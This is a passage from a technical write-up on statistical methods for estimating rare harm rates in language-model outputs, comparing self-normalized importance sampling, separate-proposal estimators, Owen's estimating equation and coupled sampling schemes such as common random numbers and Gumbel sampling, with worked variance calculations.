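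| Chance that a failure comes before a repair | Shared sample | Separate samples |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 2.6% | 0.04% |
| 99.9% | 8% | 0.008% |
| 99.99% | 24% | 0.007% |

Making failures more common in the sample made the estimate worse when the numerator and denominator shared a sample, but about 60 times more accurate when they used separate ones. The improvement leveled off only when failures were most common.

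The optimal split would have used very little of each run for the part without rare events, but Shahabuddin and colleagues gave that part at least 10% because a very small sample gives an unreliable estimate of variance. The same rule is sensible for harm rates, because an evaluator can't tell from a handful of denominator draws whether q₂ matches the target.

The method didn't spread quickly. Owen suggests that later researchers could easily have missed it because the 1987 paper dealt with a particular kind of random process. Branchini and Elvira also find a ratio of two independent importance sampling estimates in Chen and Shao's 1997 work on ratios of normalizing constants.

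In 2018, Lamberti, Petetin, Septier and Desbouvries also suggested using two proposals. They drew one sample from a fixed proposal and applied two different linear transformations to it, one fitted to the numerator and one to the denominator, so the two resulting samples are linked. According to Rainforth and colleagues, on simple one-dimensional problems this reduced the error to between half and two thirds of the best possible SNIS estimate's error. The method has no obvious counterpart for text, because we can't apply a linear transformation to a refusal to get a harmful answer whose probability we still know.

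Goliński, Wood and Rainforth (2019) independently arrived at the idea of using separate proposals in *Amortized Monte Carlo Integration*. They trained neural networks to produce proposals for a family of related problems, so that each new problem would need only a few draws.

### Target-aware Bayesian inference

Rainforth and colleagues turned this into a general framework called target-aware Bayesian inference. In Bayesian statistics the target is usually a posterior, the distribution of an unknown quantity after seeing some data, and its normalizing constant is rarely available. The framework chooses the proposals based on the average to be computed from the posterior, whereas the usual practice is to approximate the posterior first and decide later which averages to compute.

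If the quantity can be positive or negative, the framework splits it into a positive part and a negative part. It uses three separate samples to estimate the average of each part and the normalizing constant, then subtracts the negative part's estimate from the positive part's and divides by the estimated constant. With ideal proposals, one draw from each gives the exact answer. A harm indicator is never negative, so two samples are enough, one for the positive part and one for the constant.

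One of their experiments, which first appeared in the 2019 paper, estimates the probability that an unknown number x exceeds a threshold, given a measurement y. x has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and y equals x plus noise of variance 1. For a measurement of 1 and a threshold of 3, the probability is about 2 in 10,000. The researchers trained networks to propose values of x for any measurement and threshold, then compared the methods by running each one 100 times on each of 100 random problems.

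SNIS with a proposal fitted to the posterior usually produced no draws above the threshold. SNIS with an even mixture of the two trained proposals did much better and came close to its theoretical minimum error, but it still needed about 1,000 times as many draws as the two-proposal estimator for the same accuracy. For a rare event, the SNIS minimum is a relative variance of 4 per draw, so the two-proposal estimator's relative variance was about 0.004 per draw.

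In a five-dimensional version, where five numbers all had to exceed their thresholds, the two-proposal estimator still beat the mixture, but by less. It did not beat the theoretical minimum for SNIS. Goliński and colleagues suggest that the trained proposals were less accurate in this version.

The variance formulas show why accuracy matters so much. If SNIS draws from an even mixture of q₁ and q₂, its relative variance is at most 4 + 2V₁ + 2V₂ per draw, while separate samples of equal size give 2V₁ + 2V₂. If V₁ and V₂ are both 0.01, the limit for SNIS is about 4, a hundred times the 0.04 for separate samples. If both are 10, the limit for SNIS is 44 and separate samples give 40, so SNIS might even have the lower variance.

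None of these experiments used a language model, and harmful text is much harder to match with a proposal than a normal distribution is. In the toxic-story test by Liu and colleagues, the relative variance was about 130,000 per draw. Removing a floor of 4 from a variance that large would make no visible difference. Separate samples become worthwhile once the numerator proposal matches the target's harmful outputs well.

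### Owen's estimating equation

The two-proposal estimator needs a q₂ that resembles the target. Such a q₂ may be hard to find because SNIS is often used for targets that are hard to sample. Owen's 2025 method avoids this requirement by rewriting the problem before choosing the proposals.

It starts from a technique that Fieller published in 1954, which replaces a ratio with an equation. The harm rate is the value μ that solves

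Σ π_u(x)(h(x) − μ) = 0,

where the sum runs over all outputs. The unknown Z multiplies every term, so it doesn't affect the solution.

Owen then separates the positive terms from the negative ones. For a yes-or-no event and any μ between 0 and 1, h(x) − μ equals 1 − μ for harmful outputs and −μ for benign ones. The equation becomes

(1 − μ) · (total π_u of harmful outputs) = μ · (total π_u of benign outputs).

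Each total is a sum of positive numbers, which ordinary importance sampling can estimate with a variance close to zero. Let N₁ be the estimate of the harmful total, from n₁ draws xᵢ of a proposal q₁, and let N₀ be the estimate of the benign total, from n₀ draws zⱼ of a proposal q₀:

N₁ = (1/n₁) Σ h(xᵢ)π_u(xᵢ)/q₁(xᵢ)

N₀ = (1/n₀) Σ (1 − h(zⱼ))π_u(zⱼ)/q₀(zⱼ)

These are mean unnormalized weights, with a draw of the wrong class counting as zero. Solving (1 − μ)N₁ = μN₀ gives

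p̂ = N₁/(N₁ + N₀).

With Z = 50, the true totals in the toy case are 0.005 and 49.995. If N₁ came out 10% too high, at 0.0055, and N₀ was exact, the estimate would be 0.00011.

Owen gives the general method, and this formula follows from it in a few lines. His large-sample variance formula also simplifies for a yes-or-no event, to

Var(p̂)/p² ≈ (1 − p)²(V₁/n₁ + V₀/n₀),

where V₀ is the relative variance per draw of N₀. Both terms can approach zero. The ideal q₁ is the target restricted to its harmful outputs, and the ideal q₀ is the target restricted to its benign ones.

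Neither of these has to resemble the whole target. If half of the target's outputs were harmful, q₀ would not need to cover that half. Owen's examples are averages of a single parameter. He thinks it plausible, though speculative, that the separate parts are easier to imitate than the full posterior in these cases.

When harm is rare, this advantage almost disappears. At p = 1 in 10,000, benign outputs make up 99.99% of the target, so a proposal that matches them is already a good q₂ for the two-proposal estimator. If the target's refusals are hard to imitate, both methods face the same difficulty.

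The two methods still differ in small ways. Owen's estimate always lies between 0 and 1, while the two-proposal ratio can exceed 1. Owen's q₀ can also give harmful outputs zero probability. If q₂ did the same, the two-proposal estimate would converge to p/(1 − p), a negligible 0.01% too high. Owen's method needs a verdict from the judge on every draw in both samples, but the two-proposal estimator needs verdicts only for the numerator, which saves money if the judge is a large model.

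### What the second sample costs

The evaluator has to develop two proposals, generate a set of outputs from each, and compute target densities for both sets. Rainforth and colleagues estimate that this takes between one and two times as much computation as SNIS with n draws, when each of the two sets also has n draws. They argue that the extra draws are rarely wasted, because each set suits the average it estimates.

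The two-proposal estimator also requires knowing the ratio of the normalizing constants of q₁ and q₂. SNIS cancels an unknown constant in the proposal as well as in the target, but the constants of two separate proposals generally differ and don't cancel. Owen notes that knowing their ratio is enough for his method too. Language models sampled token by token meet this requirement because they have exact probabilities. The Markov chain that Wu and Hilton used to find rare inputs doesn't, because its normalizing constant is unknown.

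Errors in recorded probabilities matter more for the same reason. If the software recorded every q₁ probability as twice its true value, the estimated harm rate would be halved. SNIS would cancel an error that scaled every draw's probability by the same factor.

The hardest requirement is usually matching q₂ to the target. Suppose the target is a model's distribution tilted by a reward, and q₂ is the original model. If r(x)/β is normally distributed with standard deviation σ over the original model's outputs, the denominator has a relative variance of exp(σ²) − 1 per draw. That is 0.28 at σ = 0.5, 1.7 at σ = 1, 54 at σ = 2 and about 8,100 at σ = 3. At σ = 2, the error would be far above the SNIS floor even if the numerator were estimated perfectly, although SNIS drawing from the same models would not reach its floor either.

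The denominator is much easier to estimate if the tilt affects only harmful outputs. In the earlier example, every harmful output scored 2 points below every benign one, with β = 1. If we set the benign score to zero, the original model's benign outputs have weight 1 and its harmful outputs have weight 0.135. The relative variance of these weights is about 0.00007, so the denominator adds almost nothing to the error, and nearly all the effort can go into the numerator.

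If we sample the denominator's outputs from the target itself, every weight π_u(x)/π(x) equals Z, so the weights have no variance, but we can't calculate them without already knowing Z. For an ordinary language model, Z is 1, so the estimator reduces to ordinary importance sampling. Rainforth and colleagues recommend using the known constant whenever there is one.

If the target is the deployed model's answers that pass an output filter, Z is the pass rate, which was 0.9799 in the earlier example. Using the deployed model without the filter as q₂ gives a relative variance of 0.02 per draw. Suppose half of an unsafe model's outputs are harmful answers that pass the filter, in the same relative proportions as in the target, so that V₁ is 1. A 10% error then takes about 115 draws from the unsafe model and 16 from the deployed one, compared with 400 for SNIS with its best proposal. The 16 denominator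 answers must be filtered but not judged.

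## What coupling the two samples does to the variance

In 2024, Branchini and Elvira proposed drawing the numerator and denominator samples in linked pairs instead of independently, so that when one average comes out too high, the other tends to as well. The ratio can then be more accurate than either average. They have since revised the theory and the experiments substantially.

The estimate is the same ratio of two averages as before, now calculated from n pairs (xᵢ, zᵢ). Each xᵢ is drawn from q₁ and goes into the numerator, and each zᵢ is drawn from q₂ and goes into the denominator. A coupling is any rule for drawing the pair jointly that leaves the distribution of each member unchanged. For example, one can toss two fair coins separately, or glue them together so that they always show the same face or always show opposite faces. In all three cases, each coin lands heads half the time.

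Coupling doesn't change the distribution of either member of a pair, so both averages keep their correct means and the estimate converges to p under any coupling. The weights use only q₁ and q₂, so they don't require the joint probability of a pair.

### The three terms of the variance

Dividing each contribution by its mean gives

R₁ = π(x)h(x)/(p · q₁(x)) and R₂ = π(z)/q₂(z),

which both average 1. In a large sample, the relative error of the estimate is approximately the average of R₁ − R₂ over the pairs. The relative variance per pair is therefore

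V₁ + V₂ − 2 Cov(R₁, R₂).

V₁ and V₂ are the variances of R₁ and R₂. They depend only on the proposals q₁ and q₂, so they are the same as for independent samples. Once we fix the proposals, coupling can change only the covariance, and the estimator's variance falls as the covariance rises.

Proposition 2.2 of Branchini and Elvira gives the same variance in their mean-square form, E[R₁²] + E[R₂²] − 2E[R₁R₂]. They suggest first choosing the proposals with any existing adaptive method, then choosing the coupling that maximizes the mean product E[R₁R₂].

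Several familiar estimators are special cases. SNIS sets q₁ = q₂ and uses the same output twice, so x always equals z. The method of Rainforth and colleagues draws x and z independently, which makes the covariance zero. If q₂ is the target itself, R₂ is always 1, the coupling has no effect, and the result is ordinary importance sampling. *Deep importance sampling using tensor trains* (2022) also uses a separate proposal for the normalizing constant, to estimate rare-event probabilities in Bayesian problems. Branchini and Elvira interpret it as a special case with a particular family of couplings.

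### Pairing harmful draws with benign ones

Suppose both proposals in the two-class example produce harmful outputs half the time. A numerator draw then has R₁ = 2 if it is harmful and R₁ = 0 if it is benign. A denominator draw has R₂ = 0.0002 if it is harmful and R₂ = 1.9998 if it is benign.

As before, the relative variance per pair is about 2 with independent draws and about 4, the SNIS floor, with shared draws.

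Opposed pairing matches each harmful numerator draw with a benign denominator draw, and each benign numerator draw with a harmful denominator draw. The difference R₁ − R₂ is 2 − 1.9998 = 0.0002 in the first kind of pair and −0.0002 in the second. Both differences have magnitude 2p, so the relative variance is 4p², or 4 × 10⁻⁸.

In the earlier sample of 100 draws with 55 harmful outputs, the SNIS estimate was 22% too high. Under opposed pairing, if 55 of the 100 numerator draws are harmful, then 55 of the denominator draws are benign. Both averages are 10% too high, so the errors nearly cancel in the ratio and the estimate is off by only 0.002%. With just ten pairs, the estimate is within 0.1% of p unless all ten numerator draws are benign, which happens once in 1,024 runs and makes the estimate zero.

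Such accuracy requires equal weights within each class. The table compares the relative variance per pair in three cases, all with a harmful share of 0.5. The second is the three-answer toy case, and the third is the earlier example in which refusals make up 5% of the proposal's benign outputs. The numbers are calculated from the variance formula, not measured on a language model.

| Case | Independent | Shared | Opposed |
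|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect match within classes | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0.00000004 |
| Three-answer toy case | 2.72 | 4.72 | 0.72 |
| Too few refusals | 39 | 41 | 37 |

Opposed pairing lowers the variance by about 2 compared with independent draws and by about 4 compared with shared draws, whatever the mismatch within the classes. It removes the noise from drawing too many or too few harmful outputs, but not the noise from the mismatch within the classes. In the toy case, the remaining variance is 0.72, the same as with the best control variate.

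A shared draw also uses only one output, whereas a pair uses two. In the toy case, reaching a 10% error takes 472 outputs with shared draws and 144 with opposed pairing. With too few refusals, it takes about 4,100 with shared draws and 7,400 with opposed pairing, so SNIS is the better choice there even though its variance per pair is higher.

The biggest obstacle is that opposed pairing assumes we know an output's class when we draw it, but a judge can classify an output only after it has been generated. Sorting the finished draws into harmful–benign pairs doesn't help, because the two averages don't depend on the order of the draws.

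Another idea is to draw x, judge it, and then keep drawing z until its class is the opposite of x's. This preserves the denominator's distribution only if the proposal produces harmful outputs exactly half the time. If it produces them 60% of the time, 60% of the numerator draws are harmful, so 60% of the retained denominator draws are benign, when only 40% should be. The denominator is then 50% too high and the estimated harm rate a third too low, however many pairs we draw. Opposed pairing is therefore an ideal case, and any practical coupling has to link the random choices made during text generation.

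Owen similarly advises that the errors in his own estimator's harmful total N₁ and benign total N₀ should rise and fall together. He recommends that the values of the quantity being averaged be negatively associated across the two samples, which for a yes-or-no event means pairing harmful draws with benign ones. In the two-class example with both harmful shares at 0.5, this pairing would multiply N₁ and N₀ by the same factor, so his estimate N₁/(N₁ + N₀) would be exactly p in any run with at least one harmful numerator draw.

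Owen adds that the ratios of target to proposal probability could undo this benefit, so it may help to make the two draws' ratios positively associated. A harmful draw with an unusually large weight would then tend to be paired with a benign draw that also has an unusually large weight. This addresses the variation within classes that opposed pairing does not affect.

### The limit on any coupling

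Let a and b be the standard deviations of R₁ and R₂, so that a² = V₁ and b² = V₂. A covariance can never exceed the product of the two standard deviations. For any coupling, therefore,

relative variance per pair ≥ (a − b)².

This is Proposition S2.1 of Branchini and Elvira, applied to a quantity that is never negative. Independent draws have a relative variance of a² + b², so the largest possible cut, as a fraction of that, is

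2ab/(a² + b²).

If a = 3 and b = 0.5, the variance is 9.25 with independent draws, and coupling can reduce it to no less than 6.25, a cut of at most 32%. The worst coupling would raise the variance to (a + b)², or 12.25.

If a and b are equal, the bound is zero even when both proposals are poor, which is why opposed pairing works so well in the two-class example with both shares at 0.5. But for a harm rate, the numerator is usually much harder to estimate than the denominator. In the toxic-story test by Liu and colleagues, the steered proposal had a relative variance of about 130,000, so a was about 360. If a separate denominator sample had b = 1, no coupling could remove more than 0.6% of the variance.

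Often no coupling reaches the bound. The 2024 version of Branchini and Elvira's theory treated the bound as the variance of the best coupling, an error the current version corrects. When both variances are positive, reaching the bound requires R₁ − 1 to be a fixed positive multiple of R₂ − 1 in every pair, and the two proposals may make that impossible. In the two-class example, the best coupling pairs harmful numerator draws with benign denominator draws as often as the harmful shares permit. The table gives its variance for several combinations of shares.

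| Harmful share of q₁ | Harmful share of q₂ | Independent | Best coupling | Actual cut | Cut allowed by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.00000004 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.11 | 8.89 | 2% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 2% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.121 | 0.101 | 17% | 55% |

In the second row, R₁ is 10 in a tenth of the draws and zero in the rest, while R₂ is about 1.1 in nine tenths of the draws and nearly zero in the rest. Even if every harmful numerator draw is paired with a benign denominator draw, most pairs still consist of two benign draws, with R₁ = 0 and R₂ ≈ 1.1.

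If either proposal is ideal, coupling doesn't reduce the variance, because the corresponding R₁ or R₂ is always 1 and a constant has zero covariance with anything. Branchini and Elvira point out that proposals are never exactly ideal in practice, which leaves some room for coupling to help.

Drawing in pairs also rules out giving more draws to the noisier average. With a = 3 and b = 0.5, a 10% error takes 1,850 outputs if the two independent samples are equal in size, but only 1,225 if the numerator sample is six times as large. Perfectly coupled pairs would take 1,250. More generally, pairs can beat well-divided independent samples only if the larger standard deviation is less than about 5.8 times the smaller one.

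One way around this is to couple every denominator draw to a numerator draw and then add unpaired numerator draws. With a perfect coupling, this would reduce the total to about 870 outputs, 29% fewer than the best independent design requires.

### A coupling that makes an infinite variance finite

Branchini and Elvira also construct an example in which the coupling determines whether the variance is finite at all. Each draw consists of two independent random numbers. One is T, which is always at least 1 and occasionally enormous, and the other is ε, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. In one version of the example, T exceeds any value t with probability t^(−1.5), so it has a mean of 3 and an infinite variance. They choose the target and the quantity to be averaged so that

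R₁ = (T + ε)/3 and R₂ = T/3.

About one draw in 32,000 has a T above 1,000. If T is 1,000 and ε is 0.3, then R₁ is 333.4 and R₂ is 333.3. Independent samples would usually pair a numerator weight this large with an ordinary denominator weight, and the variance of the ratio is infinite. With shared draws, T cancels and R₁ − R₂ is ε/3. The relative variance is then 1/108, or about 0.009, so about 93 draws give a 1% error.

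SNIS already uses the coupling that fixes the estimate in the example, since it computes both averages from the same draws. Shared draws help there but make rare-event estimates worse because the quantity being averaged is very different. In the example it is (T + ε)/T, which is close to 1 whenever the weight is large, so large weights affect both averages almost equally. In a harm-rate estimate, the large weights of refusals affect only the denominator.

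We can also show directly that sharing draws can't rescue a harm-rate estimate in this way. Under shared draws, the relative variance is the average of w²(h − p)²/p². If p is at most one half, |h − p| is at least p, so this average is at least the mean squared weight. The SNIS estimate therefore has infinite variance whenever the weights do.

If a language model has a maximum output length and the proposal covers the target, the variance is finite, because there are only finitely many possible outputs and therefore a largest weight. But the variance can still be far too large for any practical number of draws, and how extreme weights coincide still matters. *The role of tail dependence in estimating posterior expectations* finds that the dependence between the largest numerator and denominator weights is essential for judging how well SNIS performs.

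### When common random numbers are the best coupling

A computer produces random draws by transforming uniform random numbers, which are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A simple way to couple two samples is to use the same uniform numbers for both, which is called common random numbers. Simulation researchers often use this technique to compare two systems, for instance by sending the same random stream of customers through two checkout line designs. Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, note that it works well for a broad range of models but has been proven to help only in a rather limited class of systems.

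The guarantees rest mainly on the rearrangement inequality. If one list contains the weights 1 and 3 and another contains 2 and 5, pairing small with small and large with large gives products that sum to 1 × 2 + 3 × 5 = 17. The opposite pairing gives 1 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 11. If each draw uses a single uniform number u, and R₁ and R₂ both rise with u, then common random numbers pair large weights with large weights and no coupling does better. If one rises and the other falls, common random numbers are the worst choice, and the best is the antithetic coupling, which uses u for one draw and 1 − u for the other.

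In the two-class example with both shares at 0.5, suppose the program outputs something harmful whenever u is below 0.5. As u rises past 0.5, R₁ falls from 2 to 0 while R₂ rises from almost 0 to almost 2. Common random numbers then pair harmful draws with harmful draws, as sharing does, while the antithetic coupling gives the opposed pairing, harmful with harmless. If the rule were reversed for the denominator sample, so that u above 0.5 meant harmful, the two couplings would swap pairings. The effect of common random numbers on the variance therefore depends on how the program turns the numbers into outputs.

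Most draws need more than one random number. For these, Proposition S2.2 of Branchini and Elvira gives three conditions under which common random numbers are best:

- Each proposal draws its coordinates independently of one another.
- For each coordinate, both weights change in the same direction as its uniform number increases, whatever the other coordinates are.
- The comparison includes only couplings that link each coordinate to its counterpart in the other sample, with separate coordinates remaining independent.

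The last condition is a real restriction. Branchini and Elvira give an example where each draw uses two uniform numbers, R₁ is twice the first, and R₂ is twice the second. With common random numbers, R₁ and R₂ are independent, and the relative variance is 2/3. If we swap the two numbers before making the denominator draw, R₁ and R₂ are always equal and the variance is zero.

Text generated by a language model doesn't meet these conditions. Each token's distribution depends on the tokens before it, and an answer need not become steadily more harmful as one of its random numbers increases. Common random numbers might still help with text, but the proposition doesn't guarantee it.

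In theory, we can describe the best coupling for any two proposals by applying the rearrangement inequality to the weights. Each numerator weight should be paired with the denominator weight at the same percentile, so that a 90th-percentile weight comes with a 90th-percentile weight. Drawing outputs this way is difficult because we would need to know how the weights are distributed before sampling. Practical methods search within a limited family of couplings because finding the best joint distribution is, as Owen describes it, a difficult optimization problem.

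Simple couplings can also be worse than none. Branchini and Elvira calculated the variance exactly in a regression example and found that the best choice was usually a coupling in which one draw completely determined the other. In a few settings, however, independent draws were best.

### Learning a coupling from data

Branchini and Elvira's practical method starts with two lists of normally distributed random numbers, one for each sample, and adjusts the correlations between them. It then transforms each list into a draw from that sample's proposal. A correlation of +1 between matching numbers gives common random numbers, −1 gives the antithetic coupling, and 0 gives independent draws. More flexible versions use a neural network to vary the relationship between the lists. Training increases the mean product of the two weights while the proposals stay fixed.

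They tested learned couplings on two problems in Bayesian statistics, giving every method the same total number of draws. Methods with two samples used half the draws for each average, while SNIS used all of them for both.

The first test was to estimate how probable 20 of the 100 observations in a simulated linear regression were, given the other 80. Branchini and Elvira knew the ideal proposals exactly and shifted each one slightly to make the problem realistic. They repeated the test 25 times for several numbers of regression coefficients and two sample budgets. In every case, the learned coupling had a lower median error than independent draws, the two simple couplings and several versions of SNIS.

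This setup suits coupling unusually well because the shifts are about the same size for both proposals. If the regression coefficients were uncorrelated, R₁ and R₂ would have the same distribution, each with a variance of about 0.04. A perfect coupling could then make them equal in every pair and remove the error entirely. In a harm-rate problem, one average is typically much noisier than the other, so coupling could not remove the error entirely.

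The second test used crime data from 47 US states. The researchers fitted a regression and asked how sensitive one of its conclusions was to a prior assumption about how noisy the data are. Sampling from the posterior would give this estimate infinite variance, so they designed both proposals to produce more of the rare draws that matter. They ran each method 200 times with 32,768 samples.

| Method | Mean relative error |
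|---|---|
| SNIS with an even mixture of the two proposals | 0.963% |
| Common random numbers | 0.597% |
| Independent draws | 0.541% |
| Antithetic coupling | 0.534% |
| Learned coupling | 0.315% |

If the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, independent draws would need about three times as many samples as the learned coupling to match its error, and SNIS would need about three times as many as independent draws. Of the simple couplings, the antithetic coupling barely improved on independent draws, and common random numbers did worse.

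The 42% reduction in error corresponds to about a 66% reduction in variance. By the lower bound, a reduction that large is possible only if the standard deviations of the two averages in this problem differ by at most a factor of about 2.6. With the values in the earlier example, a = 3 and b = 0.5, even a perfect coupling would reduce the variance by only 32% and the error by about 18%.

Branchini and Elvira did not count the samples used to learn the coupling. For the crime data, they learned six starting transformations in a pilot run, trained networks from three initial settings for each, and used a separate set of samples to choose the final version. Independent draws would need about 64,000 extra samples to reach the same accuracy. If training and selection used more than that, independent draws would have required fewer samples in total for a single estimate. A learned coupling could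 still require fewer samples overall if an evaluator reused it for many estimates or needed much higher accuracy.

Both tests sampled continuous numbers rather than text from a language model. They used explicit transformations to turn random numbers into draws, and small changes in the random numbers produced small changes in the weights. The most efficient training method uses these smooth changes to calculate how to improve the coupling. A harm verdict jumps from 0 to 1, so training on harm rates would need a different method, which estimates the direction of improvement from random samples and tends to be noisier.

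## Coupling the outputs of language models in practice

A language model's sampler turns random numbers into tokens, so two models produce linked texts if their samplers use related numbers. Each text still follows its own model's distribution, so the estimate remains valid. The variance falls only if the link makes the errors in the numerator and denominator cancel.

### Giving two models the same random numbers

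The inverse-distribution method lays the tokens end to end along a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability. It outputs the token on which a uniform random number u falls. Suppose the numerator proposal opens its answers with "Sure" 60% of the time and "Sorry" 40%, while the denominator proposal opens with "Sure" 10% of the time and "Sorry" 90%. If "Sure" comes first on both lines, u = 0.05 makes both proposals open with "Sure". With u = 0.3, the numerator proposal opens with "Sure" and the denominator proposal with "Sorry".

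A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and changing one token's probability shifts the interval of every later token on the line. Two models that nearly agree can then output different tokens from the same u. Gumbel sampling avoids this by giving each token i its own uniform number uᵢ. The model outputs the token with the smallest value of −ln(uᵢ) divided by the token's probability. Suppose both models use 0.7 for "Sure" and 0.5 for "Sorry". For the numerator model, the values are 0.357/0.6 = 0.59 for "Sure" and 0.693/0.4 = 1.73 for "Sorry", so it outputs "Sure". For the denominator model, they are 0.357/0.1 = 3.57 and 0.693/0.9 = 0.77, so it outputs "Sorry".

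In *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024) derive the exact probability that two models choose the same token under Gumbel sampling. In their example, one model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and the other gives each token 1/3. Gumbel sampling makes them agree two thirds of the time, the most any coupling can achieve. The inverse-distribution method, with the tokens in that order, makes them agree half the time, and independent draws agree a third of the time. In experiments on real next-token distributions, Gumbel sampling often came close to the best possible agreement. It also lets the two models run on separate machines, because neither needs the other's probabilities.

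The models need the same vocabulary, since each random number belongs to a particular token. Proposals made by altering the target automatically share its vocabulary. Storing a number for every token at every position would take a lot of memory. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Benz and colleagues (2024) instead save the state of the random number generator at each position and recreate the numbers when needed. They also point out a useful stability property. If a model sampled A when A had probability 0.6 and B had 0.4, sampling with the same numbers will give A again when A's probability rises to 0.7. Top-k and top-p truncation can break this guarantee.

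### What coupled generation has achieved

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) used shared Gumbel noise to estimate the difference between two models' average scores on benchmark questions. If the two models tend to be right or wrong together on the same draw, much of the randomness cancels in the difference.

In tests on models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, coupled generation needed up to 75% fewer samples than independent generation to reach the same conclusions. When two models' scores have equal variance, the fractional reduction in samples equals the correlation between the scores, so a 75% reduction corresponds to a correlation of about 0.75.

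Benz and colleagues also found that coupling changed win rates, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer. For example, when two identical models draw independently, one answer may beat the other, but when they share noise, their answers are the same and always tie. A harm-rate estimate doesn't have this problem, because its numerator and denominator are averages over single outputs, and coupling can't change their means.

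Their experiments show that token-level coupling can produce a substantial correlation between two models' scores. They did not estimate rare harm rates, and a positive correlation between verdicts has the opposite effect on those estimates.

### Shared numbers make the wrong pairs

A harm-rate estimate needs harmful draws in the numerator to be paired with benign draws in the denominator. Generating both outputs from the same random numbers instead tends to make both harmful or both benign.

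In the "Sure" and "Sorry" example, suppose every answer that opens with "Sure" is harmful, every other answer is benign, and both proposals match the target within each class. The table gives the relative variance per pair, calculated from the variance formula, for a harm rate p near zero.

| Numbers used for the opening | Both answers harmful | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|
| The same u | 10% | 0.93 |
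| Independent numbers | 6% | 0.78 |
| u and 1 − u | 0% | 0.56 |

The effect is larger when each proposal produces harmful outputs half the time. If shared numbers then led to a correlation of 0.4 between the two harm verdicts, the relative variance per pair would rise from 2 to 2.8.

Using u for one model and 1 − u for the other works in the example because "Sure" and "Sorry" are at opposite ends of the line. In an ordinary vocabulary, the tokens that begin compliant answers and refusals are scattered along it. One remedy is to sort the tokens at each position by the ratio of their probability under an unsafe model to their probability under a safe one. Sorting doesn't change the output distribution, because the order depends only on the text so far and not on u. This remedy would need testing on a real model, where a token's ratio may not reliably predict how the answer ends.

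Gumbel sampling does not place the tokens along a line, so there is no order to choose. Replacing each uᵢ by 1 − uᵢ makes the second model less likely to sample the same token as the first, but its token may still mean nearly the same thing, such as "Certainly" instead of "Sure".

### The link weakens as the texts diverge

Suppose the two models' next-token distributions differ by a total variation distance of 0.02 at every position, meaning that turning one distribution into the other requires moving 2% of the probability. Gumbel sampling then makes the models produce the same token at each position 96% to 98% of the time, by the bounds in Daliri and colleagues. The probability that the texts are still identical after 100 tokens is 2% to 13%.

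Once the texts differ, the same random numbers are applied to different contexts. If one text has an extra word, the number that selected a verb in the first text may select an article in the second. Chatzi and colleagues note the related problem that reusing a random seed doesn't reproduce the sampler's behavior when the inputs have different numbers of tokens. Saving the generator's state for each position keeps the positions aligned, but it doesn't ensure that the same number is used for words with corresponding meanings.

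The verdicts can stay linked after the wording diverges if the first few tokens determine whether the model complies. The steered proposals of Angell and colleagues that switch back to the target after a few tokens are a natural case, since their weights depend only on those tokens. Suppose both proposals begin by complying half the time, and a fraction a of the complying answers are harmful, while refusals never are. If the two openings in each pair are always opposite, the correlation between the numerator and denominator contributions is a/(2 − a) in the two-class setting. That is 0.67 when 80% of complying answers are harmful but only 0.11 when 20% are, so linking the openings helps little if the target often goes back to refusing.

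### Why learning a coupling is difficult

The proof that common random numbers are the best choice requires conditions that text doesn't meet, partly because raising one random number doesn't always move the weights in the same direction. Its effect depends on the words that earlier numbers selected. Suppose a higher number selects the word "not". After "I can", this turns the answer into a refusal. After "Do", in instructions for forging a passport, it may produce "Do not use ordinary paper", which is still harmful.

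The alternative is to learn a coupling from judged outputs. Because tokens and verdicts change in jumps, this requires the noisier of the two training methods that Branchini and Elvira describe, the score-function method. With R₁ and R₂ defined as before, it computes the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the coupling's settings, from

∇E[R₁R₂] = E[R₁R₂ · ∇ log c(u, v)],

where c is the joint density of the random numbers u and v behind a pair. Training would generate pairs, judge the numerator outputs, and make the number combinations that gave large products more likely.

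The method requires the coupling to have a density. Common random numbers and the antithetic coupling don't have one, because u determines v exactly. A learned coupling would have to use a weaker dependence, such as normally distributed numbers with a correlation of 0.9. The gradient becomes noisier as the dependence gets stronger. For one pair of such numbers, the derivative of log c with respect to the correlation has a typical size of 1 at a correlation of 0, about 7 at 0.9 and about 71 at 0.99.

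It may be simpler to try a few fixed couplings and keep the best, which needs neither a gradient nor a density, but comparing them still takes samples. In the "Sure" and "Sorry" example, one could compare independent random numbers with the opposed pair u and 1 − u by averaging (R₁ − R₂)² for each, a criterion that Branchini and Elvira also give. Even if the unknown constants in R₁ and R₂ were available, it would take about 54 pairs of each kind, or 108 in total, for the difference between the two averages to reach two standard errors. Measuring the harm rate itself to within 10% would take only 78 independent pairs.

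### Pairing opposite halves of a mixture

We can use a mixture proposal to make opposed pairs without knowing in advance which outputs are harmful. Suppose both proposals are the same half-and-half mixture of an unsafe model, a fraction a of whose outputs are harmful, and a safe model that almost never produces harmful outputs. For each pair, a fair coin flip determines which model generates the numerator output, and the other model generates the denominator output. The numerator and denominator outputs each come from each model half the time, so both still follow the mixture distribution. The weights use each output's probability under the mixture, regardless of which model generated it.

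The two outputs in a pair are then almost never both harmful. A fraction a/2 of the mixture's outputs are harmful, and the correlation between R₁ and R₂ is again a/(2 − a), because choosing a model has the same effect here as choosing an opening.

A simpler use of the same idea is to keep SNIS but draw exactly half of the outputs from each model. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. In the two-class setting with p near zero, the relative variances per generated output are

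- 4/(a(2 − a)) for SNIS with a randomly chosen model,
- 8(1 − a)/(a(2 − a)) for the opposed pairs, counting both outputs,
- 8(1 − a)/(a(2 − a)²) for stratified SNIS.

Opposed pairs beat ordinary SNIS only if a is above one half, and stratified SNIS beats opposed pairs for every a below 1. The table also includes a design without a mixture or coupling. Half of its outputs come from the unsafe model and enter only the numerator, and the other half come from the safe model and enter only the denominator. These numbers are calculated from the variance formulas, not measured in an experiment on a language model.

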